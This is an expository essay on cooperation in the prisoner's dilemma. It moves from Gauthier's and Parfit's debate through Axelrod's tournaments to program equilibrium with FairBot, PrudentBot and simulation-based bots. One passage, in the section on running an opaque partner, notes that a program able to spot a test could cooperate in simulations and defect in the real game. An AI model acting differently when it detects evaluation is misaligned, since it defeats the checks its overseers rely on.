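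In Koons's account, Danielson's reciprocal cooperator responds by refusing to deal with the broadly compliant. But it still deals with narrowly compliant people, who benefit from this boycott without joining it. Koons expects a society of reciprocal cooperators to slide back, first to narrow compliance, then to broad compliance, and finally to injustice. He proposes instead a disposition to deal only with people who share it. In his example, two people who both adopt this stricter disposition get 3 each, and two who are both broadly compliant get 2 each. If they differ, the stricter one gets 0 and the other gets 1, so neither of two strict people gains by being the only one to switch. To apply this rule, though, Rose has to know whom Bill deals with, whom those people deal with, and so on without end, which is a lot to learn from someone's face.

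### Is it rational to act on the disposition?

Suppose Bill has concluded from observing Rose that she is a constrained maximizer, and has put his cap in the post. Why should Rose send hers, when she now gets 2 by sending it and 3 by keeping it?

Gauthier answers that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) agrees that it may be rational to acquire such a disposition, but denies that this makes acting on it rational.

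His main example takes place on a desert island with two transparent inhabitants. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. This is sensible, because there is no point in threatening someone who visibly won't respond. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that one had good reason to acquire, the second man should refuse and die.

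Gauthier at first accepted this. He later required that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. On this version the man can hand over the coconut, since he now knows that his disposition was a mistake. But Parfit adds that ignoring an earlier threat saved the man's life. Acquiring the disposition has then made his life go better overall, even if it kills him today, so on the revised view he should still refuse. Parfit also supposes that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so giving up the coconut will not condemn the man to slavery.

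The obvious repair is to say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it makes your life go better. This handles the coconut case, but it undermines the case for keeping promises, because being trustworthy benefits you while people are deciding whether to deal with you, which is before you have to keep your promise. Rose would do better if she could lose her disposition just long enough to keep her cap. Her disposition is still useful when she is negotiating her next deal while carrying out this one, but in a one-shot game there is no next deal.

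Parfit adapts a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, which is rational because threats no longer work on him. While the drug lasts, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts do help the man, since they convince the robber that he is immune to threats. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw him take the drug and is already convinced. The acts now only do harm, but on Gauthier's view they are still rational because they come from an advantageous disposition. Parfit finds that hard to believe, and most readers probably will too.

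But promises may differ from threats and drugs. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) returns to Hume's two farmers. The one whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. He doesn't care about his neighbour, and his local reputation no longer matters to him. He is a bad liar, and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. To get help with his harvest, he has to promise sincerely to return it, and he can't do so if he believes he will have better reason to stay at home when his turn comes. A farmer who always weighs only the consequences of the act in front of him will therefore harvest alone.

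Gauthier concludes that the farmer should compare whole courses of action. Promising to help and then helping is better for him than harvesting alone. Promising sincerely and then staying at home would be better still. He might end up doing that, but he can't choose it as a plan, because a person who plans to stay at home isn't making a sincere promise. Gauthier also denies that the farmer could think today that the plan gives him the stronger reason, and think next week that saving himself the work does. If the farmer can see the change coming, he already believes that he won't help.

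This approach also lets Gauthier distinguish keeping a promise from carrying out a failed threat. The farmer who returns the help is still better off than if he had never promised, whereas someone who carries out a failed threat is usually worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier came to think that carrying out such a threat isn't rational, and this improves on his earlier view. The approach also fits the caps game, where Rose gets 2 if she goes through with the swap and would have had 1 without it. But comparing one's situation with what it would have been without the commitment still gives a strange answer for the man whose disposition once saved his life.

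Gauthier shows that the farmer would benefit from believing that he will have sufficient reason to help, but, as Parfit replies, a belief can be beneficial without being true. Gauthier accepts this elsewhere, when he imagines a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality and agrees that they would remain false. Parfit also reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's original argument, which used the ordinary self-interest theory to justify moving to Gauthier's own. The two theories conflict, so if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the ordinary theory is false, the fact that it favours believing Gauthier's theory is no evidence for Gauthier's theory.

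Lewis, who would defect against his own double, took a similar view of nuclear deterrence. He thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier replied that we can't approve of a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the disposition, which can be worth having even though the acts are unwelcome side effects.

Parfit seems right that the benefits of having a disposition don't by themselves make each act rational. This may not matter much for Rose's immediate purposes. If she really is a constrained maximizer and Bill can see it, they will swap caps and get 2 each, whether or not her act is rational. But it would matter if Parfit's argument could persuade her. She might then change her mind after Bill had sent his cap, and if he could see that about her, he wouldn't send it.

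### Choosing a move or choosing an agent

Gauthier's argument assumes that rational people can commit themselves in advance to playing a game in a certain way, and that others can see whether they have done so. Binmore, who also rejects the argument from symmetry, doubts both assumptions. If Rose can still choose when she plays, she will keep her cap. If she can't, she made her real choice earlier, in a different game that let her bind herself.

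Binmore has also charged Gauthier with breaking the basic logic of game theory, but Sugden rejects that charge. On his reading, payoffs describe what a player would prefer in decisions that involve nobody else. They don't settle by definition what she will do in a game, so it isn't contradictory to say that rational players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. That makes Gauthier's position coherent, but it could still be wrong, and Rose still has no answer to why she should give up a point.

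It doesn't help either to say that her disposition leaves her unable to do anything else. MacIntosh asks in *Two Gauthiers?* whether cooperation that comes from a constraining disposition can be both voluntary and rational. If the man on the island can't bring himself to hand over the coconut, we may not blame him, but his inability doesn't make his death any more rational.

A better reply to Binmore accepts his distinction. Gauthier describes the choice among dispositions as a "heuristic device", a way of working out which disposition would serve a person best, but sometimes the choice is real. A company may write purchasing rules for its buyers and show them to its suppliers, or an owner may build a machine to trade on her behalf. The person who sets the rule does so before the partner reads it, and the buyer or machine then follows it. Even if she is as selfish as the Foole, picking a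 conditional cooperator can serve her interests, because her choice of rule affects what the partner does.

Even then, the right choice depends on what others choose. Franssen argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers, who aren't making rational choices. Suppose instead that Rose and Bill each design an agent to play for them, with p at 0.6 and q at 0.1. Two constrained maximizers would earn 1.6 each, and two straightforward maximizers would earn 1 each. If the agents differ, the constrained one earns 0.9 and the straightforward one 1.2. Rose should therefore pick whichever type she expects Bill to pick. Full transparency removes the risk of picking a constrained maximizer, because it then never earns less than a straightforward one.

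The original problem returns when agents are worse at recognizing each other's dispositions. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.2, two constrained agents earn 1.3 each, two straightforward agents earn 1 each, and in a mixed pair the straightforward agent earns 1.4 and the constrained one 0.8. Rose does better with a straightforward agent whatever Bill picks, although both would gain if both picked constrained ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, allowing conditional strategies to solve the dilemma can produce a larger game that is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

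## The view that repetition makes a partner's inner workings unimportant

If Rose and Bill will meet every week, she may not need to read his disposition. She can give him a cap this week, see whether he gave her one, and choose next week's move accordingly, and Bill can do the same.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, made the best-known case for this view. His players can't make binding promises, walk away, or watch each other deal with anyone else. All they know about each other is how each has played in their past rounds together. He argues that they can still cooperate if they recognise a partner they have met before, remember what that partner did, and have enough at stake in future rounds. They don't have to trust each other or even be rational, and Axelrod thinks that bacteria meet the requirements.

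In the trenches of the First World War, units that faced each other for long periods often avoided doing much harm as long as the other side did the same. One British officer who took over a sector from the French learned that they never fired first but returned two shots for every one they received. The soldiers had little reason to trust the enemy, but they could tell whether the other side was firing at them.

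Axelrod also says that when a manufacturer starts to fail, even its best customers begin refusing to pay, complaining of defects or late delivery. Their character presumably hasn't changed, but they no longer expect to need the manufacturer. The example isn't a clean test, since a failing firm may also be less able to sue.

### Answering an act with an act

The harshest response to a defection is to stop cooperating for good. A player using grim trigger gives until the partner keeps once, and then keeps for ever. Suppose Bill plays this way. If Rose always gives, she gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). If she keeps her cap this week, she gets T now and at most P in each later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Giving is at least as good when

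R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the caps game, the threshold for δ is 1/2. At δ = 0.9, steady giving is worth 20 to Rose and cheating is worth 12. At δ = 0.4, steady giving is worth about 3.3 and cheating about 3.7, so she should cheat.

Tit for tat is milder. It gives in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so a cheat can restore cooperation by giving once while Bill keeps. Because tit for tat depends only on the previous round, Axelrod had to check just two ways of exploiting it. Keeping in every round leads to the same threshold as before. Alternating between keeping and giving earns T, S, T, S and so on, and steady cooperation is at least as good when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

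This threshold is also 1/2 in the caps game. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 2/3, while the threshold for grim trigger is still 1/2. A milder punishment may therefore need a longer future to work.

Tit for tat also limits what Rose can lose, whatever is going on inside Bill. If he keeps while she gives, she scores one point less than if both had kept. She then keeps until a round in which he gives, and that round puts her two points above mutual defection. She risks another cap only after that. Over the whole series, she can never end up more than one point below what she would have scored if both had always defected. This is probably the best argument for dealing with an opaque partner, because it doesn't depend on guessing correctly what kind of player he is.

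### What the folk theorem promises

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew that repetition makes cooperation possible long before anyone published a general proof. It covers indefinitely repeated games in which each player sees exactly what the other did. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure at least P per round by defecting. If a pattern of play gives both players average payoffs above P, and δ is close enough to 1, some Nash equilibrium produces the same averages. Each player follows the pattern because departing from it would bring permanent defection.

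Mutual cooperation in every round is one of many such patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the share of rounds in which both cooperate can take any value from none to all. The gains can also be unequal. Suppose Rose and Bill repeat a three-week cycle in which they swap caps for two weeks, and in the third she gives hers while he keeps his. At δ = 0.9 this is worth about 14 to her and 23 to him, while a swap every week would be worth 20 to each. If the alternative is permanent defection, Rose still does better to continue, even when she is about to give a cap for nothing. At that point, continuing is worth 12.6 to her and stopping is worth 10.

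So the theorem shows that two players who expect each other to cooperate can have good reason to do so, but not that they will come to expect this. If Rose expects Bill to keep every week whatever she does, her best reply is to keep too, however high δ is.

A player also might not carry out the threat that sustains the pattern. Game theorists therefore often look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies are still best replies to each other after any history of play, including one that neither player intended. Tit for tat generally fails this test. Suppose both players use it and Rose keeps once by mistake. The next week Bill copies her and keeps, while she copies him and gives, and they keep alternating. At δ = 0.9, this is worth 15.8 to Bill from the week he retaliates, whereas overlooking her mistake would have been worth 20.

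Grim trigger's threat is credible if both players treat any defection, including their own, as the end of cooperation. Once each expects the other to defect forever, neither can do better than defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a version of the folk theorem also holds for subgame-perfect equilibria, so cooperation doesn't have to rest on empty threats.

### The first move as a test

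Rose may not know whether Bill responds to what she does. Suppose he plays tit for tat with probability μ and otherwise always keeps. If she plays tit for tat herself, she expects

μR/(1 − δ) + (1 − μ)[S + δP/(1 − δ)].

If she always keeps, she expects

μ[T + δP/(1 − δ)] + (1 − μ)P/(1 − δ).

With the caps payoffs, tit for tat is at least as good when

μ ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.9, Rose needs only a one in nine chance that Bill plays tit for tat. At δ = 0.75 she needs one in three, and at δ = 0.5 she has to be certain. By making a gift in the first round, she learns which kind of player he is. If he always keeps, she loses P − S, or one point, but only once. She would also lose a point by making the gift in a one-shot game, but she couldn't use what she learned.

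Axelrod does the same calculation with his own payoffs. At δ = 0.9, tit for tat does better than constant defection once more than one player in 17 uses it. It can spread from an even smaller base if its users tend to meet each other. In a population made up almost entirely of constant defectors, a few newcomers playing tit for tat outscore the defectors if more than one in 21 of the newcomers' meetings are with each other.

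But Rose has a third option, which is to keep her cap in the first week and watch what Bill does. If he gives, she gives from then on and accepts one week of retaliation. If he keeps, she goes on keeping. Here is what each approach is worth to her at δ = 0.9.

| | Bill plays tit for tat | Bill always keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rose plays tit for tat | 20 | 9 |
| Rose always keeps | 12 | 10 |
| Rose keeps first, then gives if Bill gave | 19.2 | 10 |

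Watching first is better than opening with a gift unless μ is above 5/9. This weakens the case for going first, but watching also has risks. If Bill plays grim trigger, her opening move ends cooperation for good, and she gets at most 12 instead of 20. If Bill is also watching first, each will conclude that the other always keeps, and they will get 10 each.

### Axelrod's tournaments

These calculations assume that Rose knows which strategies Bill might be using. Axelrod ran two computer tournaments to find out what works against a wider range of strategies. He published the results of the first in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980).

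Fourteen specialists from five disciplines each sent in a program. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, steady mutual cooperation earned each player 600 points per game and steady mutual defection 200. The programs could use the history of the game but could not read one another's code. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the surviving code from the second tournament, each program received only both players' previous moves, both scores, the round number and a random number.

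Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points. It came from Anatol Rapoport, who had also proposed an early version of the symmetry argument. Eight entries were "nice", meaning they never defected first, except perhaps in the last few rounds. They took the top eight places, with averages between 472 and 504, while the best of the other entries averaged 401. Niceness alone wasn't enough to win, since a nice entry that played grim trigger came seventh with 473.

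A program called JOSS shows why sneaking in defections did not help. It played tit for tat, except that it defected one time in ten after its partner had cooperated. In one game against tit for tat, two of these defections set off a chain of retaliation, and both programs defected in every round after the twenty-fifth. JOSS finished ahead by 241 to 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

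Of the entries, DOWNING came closest to investigating its partner. It estimated how often the other program cooperated after DOWNING had cooperated, and how often it did so after DOWNING had defected. DOWNING defected if the two figures were similar, which meant the other program wasn't responding to its moves, and cooperated if they were far apart. Rose has been looking for this link between moves, and DOWNING estimated it entirely from outward behaviour. But DOWNING began by assuming that its partners were unresponsive, so it opened with two defections, many programs punished it, and it came tenth. With a more optimistic starting assumption, it would have won easily, averaging 542 points.

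Axelrod sent his analysis to the entrants in the second tournament, who submitted 62 programs from six countries. This time they didn't know how long each game would last. Tit for tat won again, and all but one of the top fifteen entries were nice.

The other results show how much a rule's success depended on the programs it faced. A more forgiving rule, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. In the second it came twenty-fourth, partly because of programs such as TESTER, which defected in the first round to test its partner's response. If the partner retaliated, TESTER cooperated and then played tit for tat. If not, it soon began defecting in every other round. TESTER exploited the forgiving rule heavily but finished only forty-sixth.

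The conditions also favoured cooperation. The second tournament's rules gave each round a 0.35 per cent chance of being the last, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.997. With those payoffs, tit for tat needs a δ of only 2/3 to sustain cooperation, so the results provide little evidence about relationships in which the future matters barely enough.

### How far the results generalise

Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the scores from the first tournament. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit for tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, while the program that originally came second won 30 per cent. When they ranked programs by how many opponents they outscored, tit for tat came last, because it can never outscore its partner.

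The ranking by wins shouldn't worry Rose, who wants as many caps as possible and doesn't mind if Bill has more. The two-stage result counts more strongly against the idea that tit for tat is the best rule in general. It counts much less against the idea that it pays not to defect first, because the eight nice programs still won 99.7 per cent of the two-stage tournaments.

Knight and colleagues got the original Fortran programs from the second tournament working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won about 31 per cent. Borufsen's program resembled tit for tat but could break out of cycles of retaliation and stop cooperating with partners that seemed random or hostile. Tit for tat was also hard to dislodge from first place when the researchers added up to four newer strategies to the original field.

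The original field suited tit for tat. The programs cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves, and many entrants had designed theirs with tit for tat in mind. When Knight and colleagues put the original entries into a field of 272 strategies, the best of them, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. Most of the top places went to strategies trained by machine learning, which cooperated with one another and exploited weaker opponents. In a similar tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, tit for tat never came first, according to *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The rules barred programs from inspecting their opponents, so the strategies that placed above it also had only past moves to go on.

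Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, studied 195 strategies in about 45,600 tournaments and found none that did well across all of them. In line with some of Axelrod's advice, successful strategies tended to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and to avoid defecting first when games were long or free of errors. Axelrod had also warned players against being envious or too clever, but a little envy and some cleverness helped. It also helped to cooperate about as often as the other strategies did.

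It therefore helps players to know which kinds of partner they might meet, even if they can't look inside any of them. APavlov, a program that won a later tournament modelled on Axelrod's, used its designer's guesses about which strategies other people would enter. It played tit for tat for six rounds, used the replies to work out which of those strategies it was facing, and then switched to the best response.

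According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a three-round sequence that opened with a defection could have distinguished several familiar strategies more accurately. But that defection would have ended any chance of cooperating with grim trigger. Playing tit for tat was safer but revealed less, since a partner that gives unconditionally looks just like one that gives only in return. If Rose is content with a swap every week, she doesn't need to know which kind Bill is unless she wants to exploit unconditional givers.

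### Before the act and after it

In repeated play, Bill can start out knowing nothing about Rose. In the first week, he gives, and he then bases his next move on what she did. Because she cares about that next move, she has a reason to give that week too. This works as long as he can see her moves accurately, she can't easily leave for a new partner, and neither knows which week will be the last.

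If Bill and Rose meet only once and choose at the same time, Bill has to move before he can see what Rose has done. His move can depend on her only through something he knows beforehand, such as how she reasons, what her expression reveals, or what her program would do. A similar problem arises when players take turns, because whichever of Hume's two farmers helps first has to judge beforehand whether the other will return the help.

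## The view that agents can cooperate by reading or running each other's programs

Rose and Bill could each write a program that reads the other's program and then decides whether to hand over a cap. They would still play only once, so neither could reward or punish the other later. But Bill's program could respond to what Rose's program would do, which gives her a reason to write one that cooperates.

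Several people had this idea independently. In the 1980s, Binmore considered players modelled as Turing machines, simple mathematical models of computers, that might exchange their code before playing. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) notes that he still thought cooperating in the dilemma was irrational. The economist Preston McAfee (1984) and Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), each described a program that cooperates with copies of itself. Howard was interested in the argument from symmetry. The economist Ariel Rubinstein returned to the idea in a 1998 book, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

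Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions for a computer and a file that other programs can read. A player who submits a program therefore also submits a description of how they will act.

### The game of choosing programs

The program version of the caps game works like this:

1. Rose and Bill each submit a program without seeing the other's.
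2. Each program receives the text of the other as input. It also has access to its own text.
3. Each program outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the payoffs from the original table.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. The rules must also cover programs that never finish, for instance by treating them as defectors.

A program that always defects, whatever it reads, is still a best reply to another that does the same. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one.

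### Matching the text

The program that McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all described compares two files. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

```
CliqueBot(partner):
    if partner's text is identical to my text:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Suppose Bill submits CliqueBot. If Rose submits it too, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and she gets 2. If she submits anything else, Bill's program defects and she gets at most 1. Bill faces the same choice, so the two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

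CliqueBot strengthens the argument from symmetry. Hofstadter's friends had to guess whether the others would reason as they did, but CliqueBot only has to compare the two programs' text. Rose doesn't need to treat her choice as evidence about Bill's, either. Her choice of program affects what his program does, so a causal reasoner like Lewis could also pick CliqueBot if he expected his partner to pick it.

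Tennenholtz extended the method to other games and to any number of players. Every player submits the same text, which lists each player's agreed move and a punishment for anyone who submits a different text. The players can then reach any combination of average payoffs that their independent strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure while the others punished them.

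As with the folk theorem for repeated games, this includes unequal bargains. In Daniel Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60 per cent of the time. If Rose were the second player in the caps game, she would average 2.4 and Bill 1.2. Bill would still have no reason to submit a different program, because Rose's would then defect and leave him with at most 1.

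CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch points out that two versions of CliqueBot will defect against each other if they differ only in a comment, which has no effect on what a program does, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. Rose and Bill could avoid this by agreeing on a text in advance. But if they wrote their programs separately, the programs would almost certainly defect against each other, even if Rose and Bill had the same idea.

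Agents could have their programs check for something looser than an exact match, but that can be worse. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked whether their opponent contained particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### Proving that the partner will cooperate

A better program would work out what Bill's program will do, regardless of how its code is written. Barasz and colleagues studied one called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate.

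```
FairBot(partner):
    search for a proof that partner cooperates with FairBot
    if there is one:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

The proofs use a fixed set of axioms and rules, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers). Arithmetic is enough because numbers can encode a program's text and every step in running it.

Nobody can exploit FairBot if these axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its partner cooperates, and soundness guarantees that the partner does. So a partner can never get T against FairBot and can get at most R, by cooperating. If two FairBots cooperate with each other, neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

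Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. Each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, which seems circular, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch says that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists consider the problem, and that without a hint all of them, including him, got it wrong at first.

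The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, then both FairBots cooperate." Logicians know how to build sentences like this in arithmetic. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so the axioms can also prove that L has one.
2. From L, and from the fact that L has a proof, the axioms can prove that both FairBots cooperate.
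3. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each FairBot will find a proof that its partner cooperates. Both will therefore cooperate.
4. So if L has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. But that is just L, so these steps amount to a proof of L.
5. L therefore has a proof, and by step 4 both FairBots cooperate.

All of this reasoning can be formalized using the axioms, so each FairBot can find a proof that the other will cooperate and doesn't have to assume it.

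Only the third step depends on how FairBot works. Löb's theorem is the general result that, for any statement, if the axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", they can prove the statement itself. This is surprising because "if it has a proof, it is true" sounds harmless. For example, if the axioms could prove that a proof of "0 equals 1" would make it true, they could also prove that 0 equals 1. Consistent axioms therefore can't prove that they will never lead to this contradiction, as Kurt Gödel showed.

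The two FairBots need not be copies of each other to cooperate. Let A be the statement that Rose's FairBot cooperates with Bill's, and B the statement that his cooperates with hers. By design, a proof of A makes B true, and a proof of B makes A true. If "A and B" is provable, then so is each part, and both are true. The axioms can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they can prove "A and B". The argument doesn't depend on the programs' comments or programming languages. Barasz and colleagues show that two versions of FairBot can even use different axioms, provided that both sets can prove everything in a suitable common core.

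FairBot as described might never finish running, because it searches through all possible proofs. A practical version, often called DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), checks only proofs up to a certain length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case and showed that two such programs still cooperate if their length limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory of such programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so the result doesn't rest on a logical error.

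The outcome depends on which move the programs try to prove the partner will make. Oesterheld notes that the argument also works with the labels swapped. Two programs that defect if they can prove that the partner defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both find a proof and defect. Someone who wrote such a program might have thought it more trusting than one that cooperates only if it can prove that the partner cooperates.

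Another version does not need Löb's theorem to cooperate with a copy of itself. It looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its partner will too. Against a copy, the two halves of that statement are the same, so the proof is trivial. This version is close to what a conditional cooperator wants, since it looks directly for a link between its own move and its partner's.

### Partners who would cooperate anyway

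FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since nothing is easier to prove than that such a program will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, as Danielson did when he criticised Gauthier's constrained maximizer. Their alternative, PrudentBot, requires two proofs before it cooperates:

```
PrudentBot(partner):
    if there is a proof that partner cooperates with PrudentBot
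    and a proof that partner defects against a program that always defects:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

PrudentBot is close to a coded version of Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. It checks whether Bill's cooperation depends on its own by working out how his program would treat a known defector. People can sometimes learn this about each other by asking around, but PrudentBot can work it out even if Bill has never met a defector, because the text of his program determines what it will do.

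The second proof needs one more axiom, that the original axioms are consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to show that no such proof exists. By Gödel's result, the consistency of the original axioms can't be proved from those axioms alone. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

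### Running the partner

Rose's program could also run Bill's to see what it does. The obvious way is to run it against her own program and copy its move. But if Bill's program does the same, hers runs his, which runs hers, and so on forever.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to keep two programs from running each other forever. His program cooperates with some small probability ε without running its partner's program, and otherwise runs it and copies its move.

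```
GroundedFairBot(partner):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run partner against GroundedFairBot
        make the same move as partner
```

Suppose both players submit this program with ε at 0.1. Rose's program will probably run Bill's, which will probably run hers, and so on. Eventually one of these runs hits the one-in-ten chance and cooperates. Each earlier run then copies that move, back to Rose's original program. The same happens when Bill's program runs, so both programs always cooperate, each after an average of nine simulated runs.

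Now suppose Bill submits this program and Rose submits one that always keeps. With probability ε, Bill's program gives without looking and she gets 3. Otherwise it runs her program, sees it keep, and keeps too, so she gets 1. On average she gets

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

Cooperating would earn her 2, so she has no reason to submit the defector as long as ε is at most 1/2. Mixing the two moves doesn't help her either, because a program that gives with probability q against Bill's earns 1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε), which increases with q when ε is below 1/2.

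With other payoffs, always defecting is no better than cooperating when εT + (1 − ε)P ≤ R, which is the same as

1 − ε ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the condition for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in a repeated game, with 1 − ε in place of the discount factor δ. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which ε can be as high as 2/3.

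The thresholds match, and so do the payoffs. The table compares a single meeting with Oesterheld's program to a long series of meetings with a partner who plays tit for tat.

| ε | One meeting: cooperating earns | One meeting: always keeping earns | δ = 1 − ε | Series: always giving is worth | Series: always keeping is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 8 | 6 |
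| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 3.33 | 3.67 |

The payoff from the single meeting is the value of the series multiplied by ε. The simulated runs correspond to earlier rounds. When the program cooperates without running its partner, it is like a tit-for-tat player in the first round, who has seen no moves yet. When it does run its partner, it copies the simulated move, as tit for tat copies the partner's move from the last round. A defector exploits tit for tat only in the first round, and exploits Oesterheld's program only when it cooperates without running its partner.

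Tit for tat's other threshold, which removes any gain from alternating between the two moves, also applies to Oesterheld's program. It matters with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, though not in the caps game. If ε is 0.4, always defecting against Oesterheld's program earns 2.6, less than the 3 from cooperating. But a program that defects at random one time in six earns about 3.02, because it sometimes cooperates in the simulated run and defects in the real one. This advantage disappears only if 1 − ε is at least 2/3, the same minimum as for δ with tit for tat.

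### An opaque partner that can be run

FairBot needs a partner whose code it can reason about, whereas Oesterheld's program only needs to run its partner's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but one can still run the network and see what it does.

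So a partner that is opaque in this sense can replace a readable one, even in a single meeting. Earlier, Rose had to meet Bill repeatedly before she could learn anything from his acts. By running his program, she can see how he acts in the exact situation she is about to face, before she risks a cap. She doesn't learn how his program reached its decision or how it would treat anyone else, but she doesn't need to, because her program only has to make her payoff depend on his move and his payoff depend on her move.

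This works only if the simulated run is faithful. Rose has to run the program that will make Bill's real move, not an older or friendlier version. She has to give it the same input it will get in the real game, and that input must not reveal that the run is a simulation. If Bill's program could spot a test, it could give in every test and keep in the real game, and he would get 3 while Rose got nothing. Repeated play has a similar requirement, since cooperation tends to break down when the players can recognise the last round.

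Rose's program predicts what Bill's will do by running a copy of it in a copy of its situation, as Lewis recommended. Lewis would still have defected, because his choice couldn't affect his partner's. But Bill's program also runs Rose's, so her choice of program affects what his does.

### How the programs treat each other

All four programs cooperate with exact copies of themselves and always or usually defect against a program that always defects. They differ in how they treat other partners.

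| | Exact copy | Same program with a changed comment | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Oesterheld's program | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects with probability 1 − ε |

A program that relies on proofs can cooperate with one that relies on simulation. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld shows this for FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its partner will, and a program that usually simulates its partner and copies the result but occasionally cooperates without simulating. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program is certain to cooperate too. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore make FairBot cooperate, which would make the simulating program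 cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists. PrudentBot can also cooperate with the simulating program after a small change. It normally requires a proof that its partner always defects against defectors, but the simulating program occasionally cooperates with them, so PrudentBot must instead accept a proof that its partner defects against them with high enough probability.

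This is reassuring for anyone who has to write a program without knowing which method the other side prefers. CliqueBot is the exception, since its games against all the others end in mutual defection.

Programs that reason about behaviour still differ in how they treat partners who always cooperate. In their interview, Filan thought it a pity that Oesterheld's program cooperates with them. Oesterheld agreed that nobody would want to cooperate with a rock that happened to have "cooperate" written on it, but said that someone who wrote such a program on purpose may have had a reason.

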